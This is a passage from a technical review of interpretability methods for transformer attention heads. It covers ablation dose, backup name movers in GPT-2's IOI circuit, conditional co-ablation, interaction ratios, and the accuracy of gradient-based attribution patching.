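| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Straight line |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Straight line |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Straight line |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Straight line |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Straight line |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Straight line |
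| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No reliable response |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No reliable response |

All seven heads that followed the law were counterweights in the broad sense. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. According to the line, its contribution rises by 0.886 logits when the name movers' signal falls from its clean value to the midpoint. This agrees well with copy suppression, as do the weights. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated at 0.82 with how strongly the name movers' output feeds into the head's query, but not reliably with how strongly it feeds into the head's key or value.

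Head 11.10 was the exception. Its response was curved because of head 10.7, which lies between it and the name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues moved head 10.7 to its counterfactual value along with the name movers, the $R^2$ of the straight-line fit to head 11.10 rose from 0.41 to 0.97. An intermediate component can therefore make a response curved even when the last step is nearly linear.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup in this circuit is the release of a connection already active in the clean model. The case is strong for head 10.7 but weaker for the backup name movers. Swapping the names changes only what differs between the two prompts, so anything the name movers write regardless of the name remains at every dose. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond to something other than the predicted name. If they respond to a general signal that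 a name has already been copied, the swap never removed that signal, and the backup heads' small slopes would measure only a minor part of their response to an ordinary ablation.

### What is known about early layers

These experiments weaken signals only in the second half of a network. The earliest core neuron is in the nineteenth of Llama's 32 layers, and the name movers are in the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12. In both models, the responding units are in later layers.

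The lack of examples from early layers results from the design and does not show that early signals have no counterweights. Choosing units by their output words favours components close to the output, where such words are easiest to read. The dose scale could be applied to a head in any layer, provided that a contrasting prompt changes the head's output.

An early head may give different results because its signal passes through more intermediate components, and head 11.10 shows that even one of them can make a response nonlinear. How the effect of a single early head changes with how much of its signal is removed remains an open question. The nearly proportional correction between neighbouring layers does not answer it, because that result concerns whole layers.

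### The dose of an ordinary ablation

An ordinary ablation also sets the activation to some value, and that value has a place on the dose scale. Rearranging the formula for $a(\lambda)$ gives the dose of any replacement value $v$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose two heads each write along a direction that favours "True", and each unit they write moves the score by one logit once all later components have responded. Head A tends to write "True" whatever the statement is, while head B writes in opposite directions for true and false statements. The made-up values below are for the prompt about "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", paired with the false statement about Rome.

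| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the Paris statement | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Output on the Rome statement | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Midpoint $m$ | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Contrast $\Delta$ | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Average output over the dataset | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Dose of zero ablation | −2 | 0 |
| Dose of mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect by zero ablation | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Total effect by mean ablation | 1.0 | 1.8 |

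Zero ablation ranks head A first and mean ablation ranks head B first. They rank head A differently because zero ablation also removes the head's average output of 2.0, which mean ablation preserves.

In this linear example, testing both statements would remove the disagreement between zero and mean ablation. On the Rome statement, zero ablation of head A raises the margin by 1.0, because the head was wrongly promoting "True". The head's average effect across the two statements is (3.0 − 1.0)/2 = 1.0, the same as under mean ablation. The choice between the two methods therefore matters most when the prompts all have the same kind of answer, or when the response is far from linear.

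Mean ablation is not always a neutral dose either. On another pair, head A might write 2.6 and 2.4. The midpoint is then 2.5 and the contrast −0.2, so replacing the head's output with its average of 2.0 gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as far out as 5.1 in their data. In the IOI circuit, the median dose from mean ablation was close to neutral for both name movers, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

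A dose can be extreme even when the activation is normal. In the example, 2.0 is the most typical value for head A, and the dose is large only because the head's activation barely differs between the two statements. The scale also suits neurons better than heads, because a neuron's activation is a single number while a head's output is a vector. A replacement vector will usually lie off the line between the head's two outputs, and the dose then describes only its component along that line.

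Resample ablation changes the signal by a different amount with each draw. If the replacement prompts are evenly split between true and false statements, about half the draws leave the signal nearly intact and the other half nearly invert it. A single draw can therefore provide very little evidence about a head, so there is good reason to average over many, as McGrath and colleagues did.

The choice can also make little difference. Gould and colleagues compared mean and resample ablation for successor head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, which is in the thirteenth of 24 layers. They calculated how much of the head's benefit to the model's predictions came from text that required the next item in a sequence:

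| Effect measured | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Both methods indicate that most of this head's benefit on sequences reaches the output by the direct route. But these results are shares of the benefit, so the two methods could still give different estimates of its total size. The comparison also leaves out zero ablation, which is the most likely of the three methods to give later layers an unfamiliar input.

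### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, a value the head may never produce in normal use. If so, later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and some of the measured harm may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, use the term "spoofing" for harm caused by the replacement value itself. Resample ablation can also cause spoofing, for example when a name mover's output from another prompt points later heads towards the wrong name.

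They replace the component's output with the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest loss, meaning the smallest average prediction error. Among all methods whose replacement carries no information about the current prompt, this one increases the loss least, because the loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under fixed replacements, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be due to spoofing, since $a^*$ carries no more information about the prompt than those methods' replacements do.

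Optimal ablation is a clear improvement for the removal question, because it separates the value of a head's information from the damage done by a bad replacement. It does not solve the problem of compensation. Every later layer can respond during the search for $a^*$, so the search favours whatever value those layers can best compensate for. A head with a good backup will still look unimportant. An early head has more later layers that can compensate for a well-chosen constant, so its effect might shrink more than a late head's when a researcher switches from zero to optimal ablation.

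*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses optimal ablation to search for circuits. For each component, the procedure starts from the average activation on the task and adjusts this constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves. Because this is repeated for every component and task, it takes far more compute than zero or mean ablation. Each constant is also optimized with the rest of the model intact, so the constants may not be optimal when a circuit search replaces many components at once.

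## Evidence from removing several heads together

Removing a head gradually, or replacing its output with something less harmful, still leaves its backups in place. A researcher can stop the backups from compensating by removing them too. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the single ablations missed part of what the heads contribute.

Gong and colleagues made this comparison on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by setting head outputs to zero. The logit difference was 2.57 in the intact model and fell by these amounts:

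| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The excess came entirely from combining the name movers with the backups. Removing the backups alone did 0.30 logits of damage, but removing them after the name movers did a further 1.02.

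A researcher who tested only the three name movers would have concluded that their effects were additive, because 0.28 is very close to 0.30. The effects look additive because the rest of the model compensates for about the same share of the loss whether one name mover is removed or all three. Additive effects within a group are therefore not evidence that the group has no backups elsewhere.

Even the joint effect understates what these heads contribute. In the intact model, the 11 heads directly supply 3.09 logits, more than twice the 1.30 lost when all of them go. The direct contributions before and after the removal of the name movers suggest why:

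| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups roughly triple their contribution, a gain of 1.11 logits. But the other 133 heads gain 1.17, so about half of the compensation from attention heads comes from outside the documented backups. Those 133 include the negative name movers, whose reduced suppression probably accounts for much of the 1.17. All 133 remain when a researcher removes the 11 heads, and can still partly compensate for the loss.

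### Scoring a head before and after others are gone

Researchers already knew the backups in this circuit. To search for unknown ones, Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of heads to remove, such as the three name movers, and then tests every other head $u$ in three steps:

1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and record the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary, $d_u = z - z_{u}$.
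2. Ablate all of $S$, then ablate $u$ as well, and record the further change, $d_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(d_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(d_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is a variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(d) = \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

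where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $i$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this measure ignores such shifts. The subtraction in step 3 removes whatever importance the head already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

### How the intact model can hide a backup

The second condition is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. The proof constructs a model with this output:

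$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

Here $w$ is a direction in the logits that favours the right answer. The switch $q$ is 1 when the heads in $S$ are present and 0 when they are removed. The backup's activation $a_b$ is 1 in the intact model. A second head, $n$, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

When $q = 1$, the formula multiplies $a_b$ by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to its activation is zero. The same is true of $n$. Any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give the two heads the same value. When $q = 0$, ablating the backup removes $w$ entirely, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

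The proof doesn't cover every measurement of the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name movers finds the IOI backups nearly as well as conditional co-ablation does, but it falls outside the proof's class of scores because it compares heads with each other. Ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name from the final position does slightly better, but it also falls outside that class because it requires knowing what the backups do. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant, since these eight already supply 0.57 logits in the intact model.

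### Expanding a joint effect into interactions

The difference between a joint effect and a sum has an exact expansion. For two heads, the interaction is what remains after subtracting both separate effects:

$$I_{gh} = d_{gh} - d_g - d_h$$

For three heads, there is also a term for whatever the separate effects and pairwise interactions do not explain:

$$I_{ghu} = d_{ghu} - (d_g + d_h + d_u) - (I_{gh} + I_{gu} + I_{hu})$$

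Larger sets continue the pattern, and the effect of removing any set equals the sum of all the terms within it. If $S$ contains heads $g$ and $h$, subtracting the effect of removing $S$ from the effect of removing $S$ and $u$ cancels every term without $u$. That leaves

$$d_{u|S} - d_u = I_{gu} + I_{hu} + I_{ghu}$$

When other heads are removed, the change in a head's effect is the total of its interactions with the removed set, and a researcher can measure that total without estimating each interaction separately. For the 141 candidate heads on the IOI task, this took 283 model evaluations. Measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567 and produces a ranking that is slightly worse at identifying the backup heads.

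The expansion is an identity, so it doesn't identify a mechanism. In the toy networks, the counterweight and the backup both interact positively with the head (0.8 and 1.5). But removing the head shrinks the counterweight's effect from −0.8 to 0, while the backup's grows from 0 to 1.5. Conditional co-ablation gives higher scores to heads whose effects grow in size, so it would rank the backup high and the counterweight low. Finding everything that compensates for a head would also require checking large negative scores, where suppressing heads may appear.

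### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score by checking whether it ranked the eight documented backups above the other candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a random one of the other candidates. A random ranking gives 0.5.

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best standard attribution score from the intact model, a gradient-based one. Measuring each head's effect only with the name movers removed gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect with and without the name movers.

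Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of a long ranking contains many errors. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. The list of documented backups may be incomplete, so some apparent errors could be real backups.

Depth could have produced a good result by itself, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When the team ranked only the heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation. They also checked whether removing other heads would reveal the same backups:

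| Heads removed first | AUC for the name mover backups |
|---|---|
| The three name movers | 0.94 |
| Three wrong heads, matched for damage, size of logit change and depth | 0.40 |
| Different heads from the same layers | 0.54 |
| The S-inhibition heads | 0.69 |
| The induction heads | 0.36 |

The matched sets in the second row were the 16 best matches among 5,000 random triples. Removing them damaged the model about as much as removing the name movers, at about the same depth, but gave a ranking slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to just any disturbance late in the network. Final normalization doesn't explain the result, because holding the normalization scales fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

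Some of the backups are in layer 9, alongside name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so removing the name movers cannot change their outputs. Their ablation effects can still grow if later components depend more on them once the name movers are gone, so a head can be a backup without its output changing. A variant of the score that divides the two sizes instead of subtracting them ranked all eight backups in its top 20, including those in layer 9.

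### Freezing the backups and removing the name movers by degrees

Removing the backups takes away both their ordinary contribution and their response to the missing name movers. To isolate the response, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.02 lost when they removed the backups.

Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a larger loss (0.90) than freezing random heads (0.27). But the test is not specific to backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient-based score caused a loss of 1.36, although none was a documented backup. One likely explanation is that this selection included suppressing heads, which keep subtracting from the correct name when frozen. A large loss shows that the frozen heads' responses were protecting the output, but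 not whether they did so by adding support for the correct name or by suppressing it less.

The heads the method selects are also only a rough substitute for the documented backups. When the team removed the name movers and the selected eight, the logit difference on a typical prompt was 0.99 away from its value when the documented backups were removed instead. When random heads were removed in place of the selected eight, the gap was 1.24.

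Gong and colleagues also removed what the name swap by Ahmad and colleagues had left in place, by scaling the name movers' whole outputs towards zero:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Size of the backups' outputs, relative to clean | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Further loss from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

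Both backup measures rise almost in a straight line, with no sign of a threshold. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that compensation in this circuit is graded, and extends it to signals that the name swap left intact. However, the figures are averages over the backup heads, so they could look linear even if individual heads had thresholds at different doses. The logit difference is less linear, as the first quarter of the removal causes over a third of the total loss.

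### Earlier heads and other models

Removing the documented S-inhibition heads lowered the IOI logit difference by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Each drop is more than four times the drop from removing the name movers. Removing the model's last step evidently does less damage than removing the steps that feed it. These results don't show how much of the earlier heads' contribution the model replaces, because most of that contribution is indirect and nobody measured it separately.

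Gong and colleagues looked for backups of earlier heads. They removed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads, then froze each remaining head in turn at its clean output to measure how much it had been compensating. They tested the induction and duplicate token heads on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens.

The rank correlation between their score and this measured compensation was low for every group: 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. The score was almost uninformative for the duplicate token heads, which are the earliest of the four groups. Either these heads have few backups or the score fails to identify the backups they have. The reported correlations don't show which is true, because they don't include the amount of compensation.

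The evidence from other models is weaker than the IOI result. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the team removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more selected by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this harmed the prediction of repeated tokens more than removing the same four with ten random heads. The harm was 6.7 times as large on average across model families, but it was 6.9 times as large when the ten heads were chosen by the gradient-based score. In three of the eight models, removing heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation. The test also measures only total damage and doesn't compare it with the sum of the heads' separate effects, so it cannot show that the selected heads were backups rather than simply important.

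### When small effects look like compensation

A large gap between single and group ablations doesn't always mean that heads compensate for each other. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They used activation patching to find a small group of heads that helps the models answer from memory, then counted how often ablating those heads changed the answer to the colour in the image.

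| Model | Heads in the group | Flips from the most influential head | Flips from the whole group | Group flips that no single head could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% | 35.3% |

Perfectly additive heads could produce the Qwen-VL figure in the last column, which Lietzow and colleagues treat as a measure of compensation and redundancy. Suppose the remembered colour leads by 4 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.4 to that lead. No single ablation can flip the answer, but removing all 21 heads lowers the lead by 8.4 logits and flips it. Single ablations in the study lowered the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so many of these heads had measurable effects that did not show up in the flip rate.

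The result still matters for attribution because a researcher who removed heads one at a time and checked only whether the answer changed would find almost no effect in Qwen-VL 7B. To tell whether compensation or the threshold is responsible, the researcher would need to compare how much the lead falls when the heads are removed together with the sum of the falls when each is removed alone.

The two models also differ in how widely the effect is spread. In PaliGemma 3B, the most influential head is 15.7, in the sixteenth of 26 layers. It is the earliest of the eight heads, so ablating it can also disrupt the other seven, though the study doesn't test whether it does.

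### Joint effects measured by KL divergence

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found joint effects both above and below the sum of the heads' individual effects. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They told the model to play characters who agree for different reasons, then ablated heads and measured the effect as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

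These are their results for pairs of heads when the model played a character who agrees out of warmth:

| Heads | Same layer? | Joint effect divided by sum | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | Yes | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | No | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | No | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | No | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | Yes | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
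| 22.3 and 18.5 | No | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

KL divergence makes these ratios hard to interpret because it isn't proportional to the change in the logits. For a small change $d$, it is approximately half of the variance $\mathcal{E}(d)$ defined above, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence. If two heads change the logits by $d_g$ and $d_h$ and do not interact at all, their joint effect is

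$$\mathcal{E}(d_g + d_h) = \mathcal{E}(d_g) + \mathcal{E}(d_h) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(d_g, d_h)$$

where the covariance uses the same probability weights. If the two changes are identical and each gives a divergence of 0.01, removing both heads gives 0.04, twice the sum. If the changes are equal and opposite, removing both gives zero. So a pair with no interaction can have any ratio from 0 to 2.

All six ratios in the table fall within that range. The measured divergences were small, at most about 0.03, so the approximation should be reasonable. The pattern could arise if heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 push the logits in similar directions, head 18.5 pushes against 22.9 and 22.3, and heads 22.10 and 22.11 push against each other. Gemma's heads may not behave this way, but the ratios alone are not evidence of interaction.

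The same problem affects larger groups, where the possible range is even wider. Removing the study's six highest-priority heads together produced only 17% to 24% of the sum of their individual effects, depending on the character. Removing ten together produced 96% to 148%.

Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem even though it uses the same variance. It compares the size of one head's effect in two conditions, so heads with additive effects on the logits score exactly zero. For pairs, a researcher could record the change in every logit, subtract the two separate changes from the joint change, and then measure the size of what remains.

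### What "redundant" means

The word "redundant" has opposite meanings in these studies. Gong and colleagues apply it to the name movers and their backups, whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects. Jain and colleagues apply it to pairs whose joint effect is smaller than the sum, and describe some of those heads as backups that can substitute for each other.

Substitution predicts a joint effect above the sum. If either of two heads can do the work of the other, removing one costs little and removing both costs a lot. A joint effect below the sum instead suggests that the two ablations destroy some of the same thing, so the second has less left to damage. Measured in logits, the main cases are:

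| Relation between the components | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|
| One can replace the other | Larger |
| The later one opposes the earlier one's signal | Larger |
| The later one passes on the earlier one's signal | Smaller |
| Both supply something that the same later step needs | Smaller |
| No interaction | Equal |

A real pair of heads can have several of these relations at once, and their effects may cancel. Stating the direction and the unit is clearer than calling a pair redundant or synergistic.

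### Averaging over many random ablations

A researcher can also ablate many random sets of heads, rather than chosen pairs or groups, and estimate each head's average effect. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did this in ten models asked to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked only what a head reads from the image, rather than removing the whole head, by replacing the image's keys and values with averages.

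Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. The team therefore blocked many heads at once, repeated this with different sets, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The score $\pi$ is the logit of the correct answer, rescaled to be 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when none are. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates how much head $h$ adds to $\pi$ on average when various other heads are blocked.

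In toy network (b), the head's effect is 0.5 when its backup is present and 2.0 when the backup is removed. A regression over all four combinations of present and absent components assigns the head the average of these effects, 1.25, and assigns the backup 0.75. The regression therefore detects a dormant backup that single ablation would miss, because removing only the backup has zero effect. However, neither coefficient describes the intact model, where the backup writes nothing.

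The linear fits explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the coefficients are accurate. But the same kind of fit explains 79% of the variance in toy network (b), so a linear fit can be good even when compensation is strong.

A second result is better evidence that heads interact. Starting from the heads with the highest coefficients, the team counted how many had to be intact, with all others blocked, for the score to exceed 0.8. They then counted how many had to be blocked, with all others intact, for the score to fall below 0.2. If effects were additive, the two counts would be equal, because heads that supply 0.8 of the score on their own would leave 0.2 when removed. The second count was much larger, so other heads could make up for much of what the top heads supplied.

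The difference between the counts grew with model size, whereas Gupta and colleagues found less compensation in larger Pythia models. The two results needn't conflict. The first is a number of heads, which can grow simply because larger models have more of them, while the second is an amount of compensation on a different task.

### Pairs in the same layer and pairs in different layers

In theory, the effects of removing two heads in the same layer can fail to add up only because of nonlinearity later in the model. Heads in different layers can also interact directly, since the earlier head's output can feed into the later one. None of the studies discussed here tests whether this difference matters in practice. Jain and colleagues report two pairs from the same layer, with ratios of 1.74 and 0.24, and four from different layers, with ratios from 0.16 to 1.51. The two ranges overlap almost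 completely, but the sample is tiny and the ratios don't isolate interaction. Gong and colleagues mapped the interactions between pairs of heads in the IOI circuit, but grouped them by role rather than layer. The 36 pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all came from different layers.

A fair comparison of same-layer and different-layer pairs would measure the logit difference for pairs of heads with similar separate effects. For each pair in different layers, it would also require ablating the earlier head while holding the later one at its clean output. Adding that effect to the later head's own effect counts the path between them only once. Any remaining gap between this sum and the joint effect would have to come from nonlinearity in other components, as it must for heads in the same layer.

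## Evidence from comparing gradient estimates with real interventions

Nonlinearity after a head also shows up when researchers compare the effect of a real patch with a gradient-based estimate. They usually get the estimate from attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute for activation patching. Activation patching takes a separate run for every head, which means 144 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching needs only one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass for all the heads.

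With $G_h$ for this first-order estimate and $\delta$ again for what the patch removes, the error is the rest of the Taylor expansion:

$$ \mathrm{TE}_h - G_h = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

A large error therefore shows that the score does not change linearly with the size of the intervention. The nonlinearity must arise after the head, in later components, the final normalization or the score itself.

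### How gradients miss important components

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied gradient estimates to edges, the connections between pairs of components. The estimates matched the real effects poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, but they still helped to recover known circuits because a circuit search only needs the important edges to score higher than the rest.

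In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models. They found two causes of these misses, saturated attention and cancelling effects.

Saturation comes from the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one gets 99.75% of the weight because its attention score is 6 points higher. A small change in the scores hardly changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the higher score by 8 points, the weight falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, while the gradient estimate is a drop of only 2.

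When Kramár and colleagues patch a head's query or key, they recompute its attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the computation. For attention components in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, this correction produced most of the improvement in the estimates. It doesn't solve the problem when they patch a head's output, because the saturated attention weights may then belong to a later head.

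Cancellation occurs when later layers offset a component's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score directly and later layers subtract 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate overstates the subtraction by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Heads with strong self-repair are the most prone to this error.

To reduce the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the opposing layer in the example brings the estimate back to 1.0, so the head no longer looks irrelevant. In Pythia-12B, this method identified three neurons that the original estimate had badly missed. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.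 The method helped less with averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

They judged each method by how quickly it led to the components with the largest real effects. They present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the real ones, so their results support using gradients to search for heads with large effects but not to measure how large those effects are.

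### Predicting the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang did measure sizes, and tried to predict the error without running the patch. They split it into the curvature term above and a remainder that depends on how the curvature changes along the way. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

$$\tilde{R}_h = \frac{\big|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta\big|}{|G_h|}$$

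A score near zero means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that the curvature term may be as large as the estimate. Adding this term to the estimate gives a corrected estimate. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$, which a researcher can get by differentiating the gradient. This takes about three times as much compute as ordinary attribution patching.

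The IOI task supplies an example in head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which has 15 sublayers after it:

| | Effect of head 4.11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With the curvature term | 0.404 | 12 |
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |

The curvature term adds 0.230, so the reliability score is 0.230/0.174, or 1.32. Nearly half of the real effect is still missing after the correction. An error this large means the head's effect cannot be linear in dose, at least for this patch and this score. Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues had classified it as a previous token head.

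Some of the curvature may come from the score Zhang and Wang used, the log probability of the correct name, which flattens out when the model is confident. Suppose a model chose only between "Mary" and "John", with a clean logit difference of 3.56. A patch that lowered the difference by 2 would lower the log probability by 0.16, but the gradient would predict a drop of only 0.06. The estimate would be about a third of the true effect even if every later component responded linearly.

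For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. Their bound on the remaining error falls as the inverse square of the number of steps. The single-step correction fails when the response changes abruptly, because a component like the toy backup has zero slope and zero curvature at the clean output.

### Local and downstream curvature

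Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. They tested this on MLP neurons, whose input $z$ passes through an activation function $f$ to give the output $n = f(z)$. The curvature of the whole model's score with respect to $z$ was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, the curvature of the activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ left errors above 750%.

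The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the chain rule gives the score's curvature as

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dF}{dn} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2F}{dn^2}$$

The total includes the neuron's own curvature, $f''(z)$, multiplied by $dF/dn$, which measures how strongly and in which direction the neuron influences the score. Because $dF/dn$ differs between neurons, $f''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the total even if everything after the neuron were linear.

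Other results in the same study suggest that a neuron's own activation function strongly affects the error in the gradient estimate. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, so only the gradient estimate differs. In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. They also tested neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only final normalization follows the MLP. The error before the activation function was still 33% for the raw logit, close to the 35% for neurons across the whole model.

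This objection doesn't apply to attention heads. Researchers patch a head after it has computed its attention weights, so no nonlinear step remains inside it, and the error measures what happens downstream.

Normalization, whether final or inside each layer, is unlikely to be the main cause of attribution patching's error, which leaves attention and the MLPs as candidates. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalization and found that attribution patching was no more accurate on average. This result isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning could have made other parts of the models more nonlinear.

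Kramár and colleagues reached a compatible result using geometry. In their simplified model, holding the normalization scale fixed when computing the gradient improves the estimate when a patch turns the residual stream by more than 60 degrees. It usually makes the estimate worse when the patch is small compared with the stream, as a single head's patch normally is.

### How large the errors are

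For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest real effects and divided the average error on these heads by the range of real effects across all heads. Each cell below gives the result as a percentage, first for attribution patching, then after a one-step correction, then after a five-step correction. In the greater-than task, a model should complete phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later.

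| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1 → 12.0 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 33.8 → 23.3 | |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 47.5 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 25.6 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 65.6 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 5.7 → 2.9 | | 41.6 → 35.8 → 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 9.1 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 | 51.7 → 43.2 → 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 8.4 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 7.8 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 50.5 → 48.7 |
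| Gemma-2-9B | | | 60.8 → 57.0 → 56.9 |

The error is much smaller for a typical head. The median error across heads was between 4% and 7% in the four models tested, and the one-step correction reduced it to about 1%. Gradient estimates are therefore least accurate for the heads that researchers most want to describe. The errors also depend more on the task than on the model's size.

On the IOI task, correcting for curvature removes most of the error in four of the five models, so curvature explains most of the error there. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error.

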